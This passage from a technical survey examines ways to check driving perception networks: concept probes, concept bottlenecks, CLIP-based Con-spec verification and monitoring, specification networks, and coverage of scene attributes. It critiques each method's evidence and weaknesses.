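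| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Almost all of the benefit came from retraining on changed images of any kind. All three kinds of retraining raised the vision transformer's score by about 80 percentage points. The improvement over the ordinary attack, which Dankworth and colleagues call significant for the larger networks, is at most two points. For ResNet-8, scores varied between runs by four to five points, more than the difference between the methods. The vision transformer's improvement of 1.3 points is more convincing because its scores varied by less than one point.

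On the unbiased signs, rule-breaking images again did about as well as the ordinary attack or slightly better. The largest gain was two points, for ResNet-8. On the digits, some of VGG-16's retraining runs failed to converge, which lowered its average to 0.913, compared with 0.986 after the ordinary attack.

Retraining on broken rules protected some networks less against ordinary attacks than ordinary retraining did. When Dankworth and colleagues attacked the retrained traffic-sign networks, the vision transformer scored 0.689 after rule-based retraining and 0.866 after ordinary retraining. M3 scored 0.788 and 0.935, and even the control, at 0.849, did better than the rule-based version. ResNet-8 and VGG-16 did about equally well either way. This comparison favours ordinary retraining, which prepared the networks for exactly this attack, but a manufacturer worried about stickers on signs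 would still have to take the difference into account.

### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

A probe can decode a concept from the representation even if the network does not use that concept to produce its answer. The rectangle experiment contains an example, though Dankworth and colleagues do not present it as one. Before retraining, the biased vision transformer had an F1 score of 0.132 on ordinary signs. Probes on the same network scored 1.00 for "red" and 0.998 for "octagonal", yet its answers evidently depended on the rectangle. An engineer who had tested only the probes would have concluded that the network recognises stop signs by their colour and shape.

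A high score for a rule is no better as evidence. If the octagon probe never responds, the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign" holds for every image because its condition is never met. Dankworth and colleagues therefore decided not to use rule compliance as their main measure.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, separate the question whether a network represents a concept from the question whether it uses the concept for its prediction. A common test for the second question, called TCAV, pushes the representation slightly in the direction of the concept embedding and measures how the output for class $k$ responds:

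$$S_{c,k}(x) = \nabla h_k(a(x)) \cdot v_c$$

Here $h_k$ is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the output for class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of images of class $k$ for which $S$ is positive. If moving the layer's activations slightly towards "octagonal" raises the stop-sign output for 90 of 100 stop signs, the score is 0.9.

This number needs a control because, if all stop signs lead to similar gradients, even a meaningless direction can raise the output for nearly all of them or for nearly none. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation with random vectors and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from the random ones. The score also gives tiny and large effects equal weight.

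A stronger intervention would remove the concept instead of adding a little more of it. With an embedding $\hat{v}_c$ scaled to length 1, an engineer can replace the representation $a$ by

$$a' = a - (a \cdot \hat{v}_c)\,\hat{v}_c$$

The probe then gives the same output for every image. If the network still recognises stop signs, it did not need this direction, though it may hold information about the shape in other directions. If recognition fails, the engineer has to rule out that the direction also carried information about the colour.

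### Probes that are wrong

A faulty probe can also cause a rule violation. According to Nicolson and colleagues, linear probes of this kind typically classify 80 to 95% of examples correctly. If 1,000 of 10,000 image regions contain a person and a detector misses the person in 100 of them, a leg probe that is wrong 5% of the time would respond to 95 of the missed people and to 450 of the 9,000 regions without a person. Probe errors would then cause more than four fifths of the violations of "legs imply a person", even though the probe's accuracy is at the top of the usual range.

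The choice of examples can prevent some of these errors. On real roads, almost every octagon carries the word "STOP", so a probe trained on photographs could learn the word and pass for an octagon detector. Dankworth and colleagues trained their traffic-sign probes largely on 7,227 synthetic images that combine shapes, colours and symbols freely, including blue, diamond-shaped stop signs. Probes for colours and shapes scored at least 0.967 in every network trained on the unbiased signs. The scores come from synthetic test images, though, and do not show how well the probes work on a dirty or faded sign. (The researchers mixed some real signs into the training images to reduce this gap.)

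Nicolson and colleagues describe three further ways in which a probe can mislead:

- Embeddings from different layers do not have the same effect on the network. Suppose a unit passes on positive values and turns negative ones into 0. A push of 0.5 changes its output if its value was 1 but has no effect if its value was −1. So a fixed push at one layer has a different effect at the next layer from image to image, and no single vector there can reproduce it.
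- An embedding can be entangled, which means that it also responds to another concept. A probe labelled "striped" may partly measure "red", and its score then mixes the network's sensitivity to both.
- An embedding can depend on location. If all the training examples have stripes on the right, the probe may represent "stripes on the right".

They recommend repeating the analysis at several layers, checking whether related concepts are as similar as expected, and plotting where in the image a probe responds. In a test on skin cancer images, entangled concepts made the explanations uninterpretable, and the choice of counterexamples (images without the concept) substantially changed what a probe measured. Similarly, two teams could train a "bicycle" probe on the same network and get different answers about the woman in Tempe if one used empty streets as counterexamples and the other used motorcycles.

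Probes also stop working when the network changes. Dankworth and Schwalbe had warned that retraining might cause this, and the 2026 experiments confirmed it by retraining the networks while keeping the probes fixed. The table gives the F1 scores of the stop-symbol probe for the unbiased signs.

| Network | Before retraining | After ordinary attack | After rule-breaking images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.596 | 0.126 | 0.157 |
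| M3 | 0.653 | 0.760 | 0.770 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.457 | 0.356 | 0.322 |
| Vision transformer | 0.196 | 0.176 | 0.191 |
| VGG-16 | 0.904 | 0.011 | 0.018 |

In VGG-16, even the octagon probe dropped from 1.00 to 0.64 after retraining on broken rules. Dankworth and colleagues describe the changes outside VGG-16 as moderate, but that hardly fits LeNet-5. A manufacturer that updates a network would have to retrain and recheck all the network's probes before relying on any rule again.

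The first column also shows that the vision transformer's stop-symbol probe initially scored only 0.196, so the search for violations of the stop-sign rule relied on a concept the probe could barely detect. That rule may therefore have contributed little to the transformer's small gain from rule-based retraining.

### Networks that pass through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, developers build the concepts into the network instead of looking for them afterwards. A first part predicts a list of concepts from the image, and a second part computes the class from these predictions alone:

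$$x \;\rightarrow\; (c_1, \dots, c_n) \;\rightarrow\; y$$

Schwalbe and Schmid (2019) proposed finding or enforcing human concepts inside a network, so that engineers can write requirements using those concepts and examine the network in smaller pieces. Schwalbe and Schels, in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, developed the idea for use with the car industry's functional safety standard.

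A bottleneck removes much of the doubt about whether the network uses its concepts, because the second part of the network receives only those concepts as input. The second part is also easy to verify. Dankworth and colleagues list 13 concepts for traffic signs. If each is either present or absent, there are 8,192 combinations, and a computer can check all of them against the rules. The first part remains as hard to specify as any other perception network.

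How much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses depends on how complete its list of concepts is. Signs for speed limits of 30 and 50 have the same shape and colours, so a bottleneck without a concept for the number could not tell them apart, however well its first part recognised the other concepts. Pedestrians are harder to describe than signs, so a list of concepts for them is more likely to omit a useful feature.

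Even when a concept is left out of the bottleneck, the network can learn to use it through leakage, in which the values of other concepts carry information beyond what their names describe. Suppose a bottleneck gives "legs" a value of 0.97 under a street lamp and 0.93 elsewhere. Both values mean that legs are present, but the second part of the network can use the difference to detect the lamp. Accuracy may look fine even though the network relies on the shortcut that the bottleneck was supposed to exclude. Rounding every value to 0 or 1 removes this difference, but it also discards the network's uncertainty, which matters when a pedestrian is only half visible. Rounded values can still leak information if training leads the network to report an absent concept as present.

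A concept's name also does not guarantee that the model predicts it from the right part of the image. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier work which found that some bottleneck models predict concepts from parts of the image far from the object.

With a bottleneck, developers also have to choose the concepts before training and label enough images for each. Dankworth and colleagues give this as a reason for adding probes after training instead, since engineers may not know every relevant concept in advance and may need new ones when a system moves to a new area. If a team first encounters e-scooters after its network is in use, it can train a probe for "standing on a board" on the existing network, while a bottleneck would need a new concept and at least some retraining.

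## Using a vision-language model to define concepts

Concept probes need labelled example images for every concept. A vision-language model such as CLIP can define a concept without them. It represents images and text as vectors in the same space, and its training on captioned images placed pictures of wheels close to sentences about wheels. An engineer can therefore write a caption that mentions wheels and use its vector as the definition. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) builds a specification language called Con-spec on this idea and tries to prove rules written in it for an ordinary image classifier.

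### The strength predicate

The basic statement in Con-spec is the strength predicate, which compares two concepts in one image:

$$\text{wheels} > \text{ears} \;\text{ holds for } x \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_{\text{wheels}}(x) > s_{\text{ears}}(x)$$

Here $s_c(x)$ is a number for the strength of concept $c$ in image $x$. The only other basic statement, $\text{predict}(x, c)$, holds when the network assigns $x$ to class $c$. Engineers combine these statements with "and", "or" and "not", which also gives them "if". A rule for trucks might be

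$$\text{predict}(\text{truck}) \Rightarrow \text{wheels} > \text{ears}$$

Mangal and colleagues treat such a rule as a formal explanation. If it holds, the network outputs "truck" when its representation resembles wheels more than ears.

Comparing two concepts' scores avoids the threshold that was a weak point of the fuzzy-logic rules, but it does not show that either concept is present. One score will still be higher in a photograph of a bare wall. Con-spec has a separate expression for presence, but it only means that a concept is stronger than every concept on a list, usually of concepts that do not belong in the image. Comparing scores also assumes that the scores for different words share a scale. If captions about text generally score lower than captions about tails, "text > tail" will fail even on a truck covered in lettering.

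Mangal and colleagues decided which comparisons to require using RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with human annotations for 18 attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if annotators had marked it in more than 70% of that class's training images. Trucks have six relevant attributes: wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long and tall. Each should be stronger than each of the 12 others, such as wings and tail, which makes 6 × 12 = 72 predicates. A class with $r$ relevant attributes has $r(18 - r)$ predicates, and the ten classes together have 522. Frogs contribute only 17, because their one relevant attribute is "wet".

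### From captions to the network's own representation

CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and in the version used here both produce 512 numbers. To define "metallic", Mangal and colleagues inserted the word into about 70 caption templates, such as "a photo of a {} object" and "a blurry photo of the {}", and averaged the resulting vectors. They averaged because each valid caption gives a slightly different vector. The strength of a concept is then the cosine similarity between the image's vector $z$ and the averaged caption vector $q_c$:

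$$s_c = \cos(z, q_c) = \frac{z \cdot q_c}{\lVert z \rVert \, \lVert q_c \rVert}$$

With CLIP's own image vectors, this formula would only measure CLIP. The network under test was ResNet18, a convolutional classifier with its own 512-number representation. Earlier researchers had found that an affine map, which multiplies a vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, can approximate CLIP's image vectors from those of another network. Mangal and colleagues fitted such a map by minimising the average squared error over the training images:

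$$\min_{M,\,d}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \lVert M f_{\text{enc}}(x) + d - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $f_{\text{enc}}$ is ResNet18's encoder, $g$ is CLIP's image encoder and $N$ is the number of images. Fitting the map requires images but no concept labels. On test images, the map reached an R² of 0.786, accounting for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors. Mangal and colleagues call this high, but the unexplained variation could include the details that separate two similar concepts.

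### Why the check needs only the head

ResNet18's encoder has many layers, and a proof that covered all of them would be very expensive. Mangal and colleagues prove that they can leave the encoder out:

$$(f, s, B) \models e \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad (f_{\text{head}}, \hat{s}, f_{\text{enc}}(B)) \models e$$

The left side means that the network $f$ satisfies rule $e$ on every image in a set $B$. The right side means that the head satisfies the rule on every embedding the encoder produces from those images, where $\hat{s}$ computes concept strengths directly from embeddings. The two are equivalent because an image affects the predicted class and the concept strengths only through its embedding, so $f$ satisfies the same rules on any two images with the same embedding.

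The head of this ResNet18 is a single linear layer that turns 512 numbers into ten class scores. To check the truck rule, a solver searches for a counterexample, which is an embedding $w$ that meets four conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
& l_i \le w_i \le u_i \quad \text{for every } i \\
& (A_{\text{truck}} - A_k)\cdot w + b_{\text{truck}} - b_k \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other class } k \\
& z = Mw + d \\
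& \frac{z \cdot q_{\text{ears}}}{\lVert z \rVert \lVert q_{\text{ears}} \rVert} > \frac{z \cdot q_{\text{wheels}}}{\lVert z \rVert \lVert q_{\text{wheels}} \rVert}
\end{aligned}$$

The first line restricts the search by setting a lower and an upper limit on each number in the embedding. The second requires "truck" to have the highest score, where $A$ and $b$ are the head's weights and offsets. The third maps the embedding into CLIP's space, and the last requires the concept "ears" to be stronger than "wheels".

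Only the last condition is non-linear, because the length $\lVert z \rVert$ depends on $w$. But this length is positive and divides both sides, so it cancels. The caption vectors are fixed, so their lengths are constants. This leaves a set of linear inequalities, which the solver handled in at most a few seconds per rule. Mangal and colleagues also used it to maximise $\varepsilon$, the margin by which ears score higher than wheels, to see how badly a rule can fail.

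The box can contain points that violate the rule even when every photograph it was built around satisfies it. Suppose the mapped vectors have only two numbers, with "wheels" at (1, 0) and "ears" at (0.6, 0.8). The rule then holds whenever the first number is more than twice the second, so two truck photographs at (2, 0) and (5, 1.5) both satisfy it. The smallest box around them has four corners (a box in 512 dimensions has $2^{512}$), including (2, 1.5), where ears score 2.4 and wheels 2 before dividing by the vector's length. The solver finds a violation of 0.4 at that corner, although perhaps no photograph would ever map to it.

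The theorem does not have this problem, because it refers to the embeddings that real inputs produce. Nobody can calculate the set of embeddings for all photographs of trucks, so Mangal and colleagues approximated it with boxes.

### What a successful proof would establish

Suppose the solver finds no counterexample to the truck rule in a box. Then, for every image whose ResNet18 embedding lies in the box and whose predicted class is "truck", the mapped embedding has a higher cosine similarity to the averaged wheels captions than to the averaged ears captions. Unlike a test result, this covers images nobody has collected.

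The image need not contain wheels, or even a truck. To connect the proof to actual wheels, a team would have to show on labelled images that the caption vector responds to wheels and that the map preserves this response. The team would also need field data to estimate how often new photographs fall inside the box. The rule can hold even if the head ignores wheels, because the embeddings it classifies as trucks may happen to lie on the wheels side of the boundary. The interventions described earlier for concept probes would better test what the head uses.

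### Proofs attempted on RIVAL10

ResNet18 classified 96.73% of the RIVAL10 test images correctly. CLIP scored 98.79% without any training on these classes, by choosing the class whose captions were most similar to the image.

Before attempting any proofs, Mangal and colleagues counted how often the predicates held on test images of the right class. For trucks, nearly all held consistently, except those involving "text". The pattern was similar whether they used CLIP's own vectors or vectors mapped from ResNet18. They take this as evidence that the concept vectors and the map are good. Since the "text" predicates also failed in CLIP alone, their failure probably has more to do with the caption vector than with ResNet18.

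They then tried to prove only the predicates that held on more than 95% of the training images, and tried three kinds of box.

| Method | Images enclosed by a box, for trucks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | All images that ResNet18 classifies as trucks | Largest violations |
| A2 | Only the trucks that it classifies correctly | Smaller violations for every rule |
| A3 | Groups of images that activate neurons in a similar pattern (11 boxes) | Smaller still overall, with different rules satisfied in different boxes |

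The truck rule closest to holding was "rectangular > patterned", while "wheels > coloured eyes" had a large violation. Mangal and colleagues interpret a small violation as a sign that the rule is likely to hold. But $\varepsilon$ measures the violation only at the worst point in the box, not how often the rule fails. They tried to prove only rules that held on more than 95% of the training images, so "wheels > coloured eyes" must have held that often despite its large violation.

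They expected the smaller violations under A2, reasoning that a network should satisfy more rules when its answer is right. Geometry alone guarantees part of this result. The A2 box lies inside the A1 box, so its largest violation can't exceed the largest in the A1 box.

Every rule held in two of the truck boxes and one of the ten car boxes, but each of these boxes contained a single embedding, so the proof showed no more than a test on that one input would have. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much as local robustness proofs do, and that many violations come from noise in the boxes.

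Mangal and colleagues did no better when they tried to verify CLIP itself. They drew boxes that extended 0.25, 1 or 2 standard deviations from the average vector of each class, and the solver found a counterexample to every rule. The violations grew from about 0.3 in the smallest boxes to about 6 in the largest. Two cosine similarities can differ by at most 2, so these values also depend on the length of the vectors and are not differences in similarity. To check that the boxes contained realistic inputs, they generated pictures from the average vector for cars, and these had recognisable car features. This suggests that the centre of the box is realistic, but counterexamples can lie at its edges.

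### A plane that ResNet18 classifies as a ship

ResNet18 classifies one RIVAL10 photograph of a plane as a ship, while CLIP classifies it correctly. When Mangal and colleagues mapped ResNet18's embedding of the photograph into CLIP's space and compared the result with the class captions, the best match was "ship".

They call a map faithful if it gives exactly CLIP's vector for every possible image:

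$$M f_{\text{enc}}(x) + d = g(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

If the map were faithful, both routes would have given the same vector and therefore the same class. Here the two vectors differ enough to change the class, so the map is not faithful on this input. A high R² cannot rule out such cases, because it summarises the error over many images.

The confusion may come from ResNet18's encoder rather than the affine map. If the encoder gives this plane almost the same embedding as a ship, no map could separate the two, and the mapped vector accurately reflects what the encoder lost. But if the encoder kept the difference and the map dropped it, a rule checked through the map would apply to a distorted copy of the representation. ResNet18's wrong answer makes the first explanation more plausible but doesn't prove it.

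### Locating errors in the encoder or the head

In *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025) later turned this kind of disagreement into a debugging method. The paper shares six authors with Con-spec and uses the same ResNet18, CLIP and map, but it replaces proofs with statistics. They took the images that ResNet18 misclassified and CLIP classified correctly. If the mapped embedding led to a different class from CLIP's, they attributed the error to the encoder. If it led to the right class, they attributed the error to the head.

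ResNet18 misclassified 163 test images, and CLIP was right on 145 of them. Of those 145, 61 were encoder errors and 84 were head errors. The plane described above would be an encoder error. In one head error, the mapped embedding of a ship was still classified as "ship", but ResNet18 output "dog".

To test the method, Hu and colleagues damaged parts of the network by randomising the weights of a few neurons.

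| Location of the damage | Encoder errors | Head errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 84 |
| Encoder | 4,271 | 405 |
| Head | 101 | 4,571 |
| One block of the encoder | 1,183 | 3,064 |
| The same block, counted as part of the head | 438 | 3,809 |

The method located the damage when it was spread over the whole encoder or confined to the head. When only one block of the encoder was damaged, the method wrongly attributed 72% of the errors to the head. Moving the boundary so that the block belonged to the head shifted the counts in the right direction, but a team could not use the method to find a faulty layer. The damaged networks also got most of the test set wrong, so they are a poor stand-in for a network that fails on 3% of images.

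To find the concepts behind the errors, Hu and colleagues then calculated how often each predicate held for a group of images and compared the result with that for correctly classified images. The eight trucks with encoder errors differed most on predicates such as "wheels > tail" and "text > horns", by 0.25 to 0.45. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network is specifically faulty on images containing wheels or text, and that developers could use such predicates to select images for retraining. But in a group of eight, two images are enough to change how often a predicate holds by 0.25. The finding about text is also doubtful because CLIP's own vectors failed the "text" predicates too.

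### Checking a network while it runs

The same predicates can be used to monitor ResNet18 at run time. For each class, Hu and colleagues recorded which predicates usually hold when ResNet18 is right and which usually hold when it is wrong. The monitor evaluates all the predicates for a new image and raises an alarm if the result overlaps more with the pattern for wrong answers than with the pattern for right ones. It needs ResNet18's embedding, the map and the stored caption vectors, but does not need to run CLIP.

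For adversarial images, the monitor detected 63 to 74% across three standard attacks and a mixture of attacks. It correctly passed 79 to 95% of the unchanged images. (A fourth attack hardly affected ResNet18, and the monitor detected only about 10% of those images.)

For ordinary misclassifications, the paper's introduction reports a detection accuracy of about 80%, but its results table gives an overall detection rate of 16.3%, with 95.1% of correct answers passing without an alarm. ResNet18 would make about 327 errors in 10,000 images. At those rates, the monitor would catch 53 of them and raise 474 false alarms. The paper attributes the low detection rate to there being few errors from which to build the patterns.

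The table is also inconsistent. Detection rates for individual classes range from 50 to 100%, so no average of them could be as low as 16.3%. About 40 misclassified images remained for testing, or about four per class, so figures such as 80% for trucks are very uncertain. For the class of horses and similar animals, the monitor raised an alarm on 92% of the correct answers.

A simpler monitor would run CLIP alongside ResNet18 and raise an alarm whenever they disagree. Based on the reported accuracies, it would have caught at least 145 of the 163 errors and raised roughly 40 false alarms. Hu and colleagues mention this option but consider CLIP too heavy to run in deployment.

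CLIP also has to be reliable in the conditions the perception system will face. Hu and colleagues found that its accuracy fell to 14.8% when brightness changed, whereas people tolerated large changes of brightness in the experiments on human thresholds. A road-scene network has to handle low sun, tunnels and darkness, so a team could not use this version of CLIP to judge errors in such images, let alone to define the concepts in a specification for night driving.

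### Objections to definitions from captions

Dankworth and colleagues, who trained their own probes on labelled images, criticise Con-spec for relying on similarity between words and images. Words can be ambiguous, as in an example from RIVAL10 that they do not mention. The attribute "tail" is relevant only to the horse-like animals, so one of the rules for planes is "metallic > tail", although planes have tails too. If CLIP's vector for "tail" responds to a plane's tail, the rule can fail even when the network has made no mistake.

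They also expect captions to be poor at separating visually similar things, such as a circle and an octagon, which matters for a stop sign. If the two caption vectors point in almost the same direction, a small error in the map can reverse the comparison between them. Dankworth and colleagues did not measure how close the vectors are, so this objection is a plausible conjecture.

Their last objection is that Con-spec examines a single layer, while simple visual concepts may appear mainly in earlier layers and fade later. Mangal and colleagues do not seem to have replied in print, but the debugging study partly answers it. That study also fitted a map from an earlier layer of ResNet18 and got an R² of 0.749, only slightly lower than before, so the method does not have to use the last layer. However, using an earlier layer leaves more of the network in the head, including non-linear steps,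 and the verification problem would no longer be a simple linear one.

Other recent work gives some support to the general concern. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) grouped the class vectors of models such as CLIP into trees and checked whether the trees made sense to people. They found a persistent trade-off between plausible trees and accurate classification from captions, so a team that picks its vision-language model by accuracy may get a worse dictionary. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), which also takes its concepts from CLIP's text encoder, notes that CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate regions of the shared space. Comparing two captions with the same image cancels any offset that affects both captions equally,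 but not one that varies from word to word.

Researchers still rely on this assumption. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) bases its guarantees on the assumption that similarity to a concept's vector measures how strongly the concept is present. As with Con-spec, such a guarantee can be mathematically sound and still be about something other than what the engineer meant by the concept's name.

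### Networks trained to serve as definitions

Two years before Con-spec, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a different source of meaning. They train a separate network, called a specification network, for each term that engineers cannot define in pixels. If $f$ is a network that drives a car and $g$ is a specification network that detects stop signs, the requirement becomes

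$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) = \text{decelerate}$$

A verification tool translates both networks into constraints, neuron by neuron, and searches for an image on which $g$ detects a stop sign but $f$ does not brake. Unlike Con-spec, this method includes the encoder, so a proof applies directly to pixels.

This approach is limited to small networks. Xie and colleagues tested networks with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons, on handwritten digits and on ten classes of German traffic signs reduced to 16 by 16 pixels. One of their properties required the tested network to output a class whenever the specification network detected it. The tool proved this for all the traffic-sign networks, with no restriction on the input. For the digits, it found counterexamples in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues attribute the success on traffic signs to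 the low resolution of the images.

As with concept probes, a proof is only as informative as the specification network is accurate. The specification network can also share the tested network's mistakes. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend training it on different data and preferably with a different architecture. Earlier results on error consistency suggest that different data may matter more than a different architecture. Xie and colleagues also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply specification networks as references, which would prevent a team from adjusting the definition of "pedestrian" to suit its own product.

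They also have a way to avoid unrealistic counterexamples, which Mangal and colleagues had trouble doing with boxes. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does so badly on unfamiliar inputs. The rule can then apply only to images that the autoencoder reproduces well:

$$d(x, g(x)) \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; P(x, f(x))$$

Here $g$ is the autoencoder, $d$ measures the difference between an image and its reproduction, and $P$ is the original requirement. Which images count as "realistic" then depends on another learned network. Xie and colleagues checked a property of this kind that required high confidence on familiar inputs, and none of the tested networks satisfied it.

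A specification network does not show how the tested network reaches its answer. It could confirm that a car brakes for stop signs even if the car's network relies on the pole. Con-spec at least examines the tested network's representation. Dankworth and colleagues make a similar criticism and add that separate networks increase the training effort. But the independence is useful for a requirement about behaviour, because retraining the car's network does not change the definition of a stop sign. Con-spec would need a new map after every encoder update.

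### Proposals for using foundation models in assurance

Foundation models, such as CLIP, are large models trained on broad data for many uses. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for using them to make vehicles, drones and robots safer. It reports no new experiments. Neider, who helped to devise specification networks, is a co-author.

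Zheng and colleagues mainly propose using foundation models as assistants and having an independent tool check their output wherever engineers can state what counts as correct. For example, a model might translate a traffic rule into a formal requirement. A checker would then look for contradictions, a simulator would run the resulting tests, and the model would revise its translation in response to failures. They also want human review, because a formula can be syntactically valid and still misrepresent the rule it came from.

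Con-spec gives CLIP a larger role than this. The solver checks the logic, but CLIP supplies the meaning of "wheels", and no formal tool can check that meaning. Under the agenda's principle, a team would have to test each caption vector against labelled images before relying on it. This would take far fewer labels than training a network, but the team would still have to do some of the labelling that captions were meant to avoid.

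Zheng and colleagues describe a related gap between the physical world, a network's representation and the symbols that other software uses. If a perception system omits a pedestrian from its description of a scene, later reasoning can be formally correct about a world without that pedestrian. They propose that each symbol record its uncertainty, the evidence for it and the conditions under which it is valid. They also propose that a component should report "unknown" when those conditions fail. In the debugging study's setting, a monitor could report "unknown" for a strongly darkened image instead of comparing it with captions that CLIP cannot match reliably.

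Zheng and colleagues also propose an order of work, starting with tasks that have a clear test of correctness, such as checking translated specifications or verifying small components. Researchers would then combine these results into arguments about whole systems and later add monitoring throughout a system's life. They would verify foundation models directly only in the last stage, beginning with small models for narrow tasks. Zheng and colleagues do not consider this last stage a precondition for deploying a system if engineers can establish in other ways that the system is safe.

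## Testing against a list of scene attributes

Engineers can also organise a network's test data by human categories and leave its layers alone. They choose attributes such as weather, pose and clothing colour, label every test image with them, and check which combinations the test set contains. They then compare the network's performance across slices, which are subsets of the test data that share some property, such as images of pedestrians at night. The results are in the same terms as the ODD, and if the network performs poorly on a slice, developers know which images to collect.

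### Counting combinations

Suppose a team lists ten attributes with five values each. There are $5^{10}$ = 9,765,625 full combinations, far too many to test. The number of pairs of values is much smaller:

$$\binom{10}{2} \times 5^2 = 45 \times 25 = 1{,}125$$

Each image has one value for each attribute, so it covers 45 pairs. A test set needs at least 25 images to cover every pair, and in practice somewhat more, because the images repeat some pairs.

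*Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018) proposed measuring coverage for driving networks as the share of possible pairs of attribute values that a dataset contains. Engineers can count triples or larger groups in the same way, which *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) calls t-way coverage. The last column of this table is calculated on the assumption that all values are equally likely and independent of one another.

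| Size of group | Possible combinations | Covered by one image | Covered by 100 random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two attributes | 1,125 | 45 | 98% |
| Three attributes | 15,000 | 120 | 55% |
| All ten attributes | 9,765,625 | 1 | 0.001% |

Scene attributes are distributed far less evenly in real traffic. If one image in 100 shows snow and one in 100 shows a wheelchair user, only about one in 10,000 shows both. Even simulated driving leaves large gaps. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated test drives into scenario classes. Overtaking occurred in 0.25% of the segments, and the drives covered 26% of the scheme's classes.

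Some attribute combinations missing from the tests are impossible, such as heavy snowfall on a dry road, and a team has to exclude them before the coverage percentage is very informative. *ComOpT* (2021), a tool that generates driving scenarios, lets testers exclude combinations and then chooses the next scenario to increase coverage as much as possible.

### What a covered pair reveals

If no test image combines "pushing a bicycle" with "night", pairwise coverage reveals the gap at once. Full pairwise coverage is weaker evidence, because some failures need three conditions together. The following images cover every pair in a short description of the Tempe crash without reproducing it:

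- an adult pushing a bicycle over a crosswalk at night
- an adult pushing a bicycle across the road by day, away from any crosswalk
- an adult without a bicycle crossing at night, away from any crosswalk

Coverage also treats a pair of values as covered whether the test set contains one image with that pair or a thousand. If a network misses 20% of the people in such images, testing it on one image has only a 20% chance of revealing the weakness. With ten images, the chance of seeing at least one miss rises to 89%. Coverage therefore helps a team decide what to collect, but the team still needs enough images in each slice to estimate a failure rate.

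Some coverage measures correlate with the number of failures that tests find. *Towards Reliable AI* (Neelofar and Aleti, 2023) reports a strong correlation between its measures and the bugs found in simulated tests of whole vehicles. *PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) describes each test by the shape of the surroundings the vehicle could physically reach, and reports a high correlation between coverage measured this way and the number of crashes found. Larger test suites tend to cover more and find more crashes, so comparisons between suites of equal size are the most informative. Crashes also depend on planning and control, so these correlations do not isolate the effect of the perception network.

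### Labelling attributes automatically

Few driving datasets record a pedestrian's age or clothing. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, used CLIP to add such labels. They cut each pedestrian out of the image, discarded those who were too small to judge, and had CLIP choose between the possible values for gender, age, skin colour, clothing colour and blur. An algorithm called SliceLine then ranked every slice defined by one or two attributes:

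$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\,\frac{e_S - e_D}{e_D} - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{|D| - |S|}{|S|}$$

Here $e_S$ is the share of people that the network misses in slice $S$, $e_D$ is the share it misses in the whole dataset $D$, and $|S|$ and $|D|$ are the number of people in each. With $\alpha$ = 0.95, a slice with four times the average miss rate gets 2.85 from the first term. The second term subtracts 0.45 if the slice contains 10% of the people and 4.95 if it contains 1%, which keeps tiny slices from ranking at the top.

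CLIP's labels are often wrong. Gannamaneni and colleagues checked 60 examples of each label by hand. In BDD100k, a collection of driving images, 95% of the people whom CLIP had labelled "adult" were adults, but only 48% of those it had labelled "not blurry" were sharp. Such mistakes mix the two groups and make the difference between them look smaller. To correct for this, they estimate the true miss rate from the observed ones:

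$$e_S \approx \frac{p_{\neg C}\,e_C - (1-p_C)\,e_{\neg C}}{p_C + p_{\neg C} - 1}$$

The observed miss rates are $e_C$ for people CLIP labelled as having the attribute and $e_{\neg C}$ for everyone else, and $p_C$ and $p_{\neg C}$ are the fractions of those labels that are correct. Suppose the network misses 22.5% of the people labelled "dark clothing" and 7.5% of the rest, and that 70% of the "dark clothing" labels and 90% of the other labels are correct. The corrected miss rate for dark clothing is then (0.9 × 0.225 − 0.3 × 0.075) / 0.6 = 30%. If the denominator is close to zero, the labels contain almost no information, and the algorithm discards the slice.

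The correction assumes that the network under test misses people equally often whether or not CLIP labelled them correctly. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that this does not always hold. Poor lighting on a person, for example, could easily cause errors in both networks. Their exact formula has extra terms for this dependence, but they omit these terms in practice because estimating them takes too much human labelling.

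They tested the method on CelebA, a set of 202,599 celebrity photographs with human labels for 40 attributes. The network under test was an image classifier that should have answered "person" every time and did so on 94.44% of the photographs. The seven weakest slices the method found all involved hats and included the six weakest according to the human labels. The network often answered "artifact", probably because it treated the hat as the main object. For women with hats, the classifier's true error rate was 69%, while the method's estimate was 38% before correction and 61% after. For people with hats and no beard, the correction overshot, giving 69% when the true rate was 51%.

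### Weak slices in three perception networks

Gannamaneni and colleagues then examined one object detector and two segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. The averages in the table are calculated from the paper's figures for each slice.

| Network and dataset | Average miss rate | Weakest slice | Corrected miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
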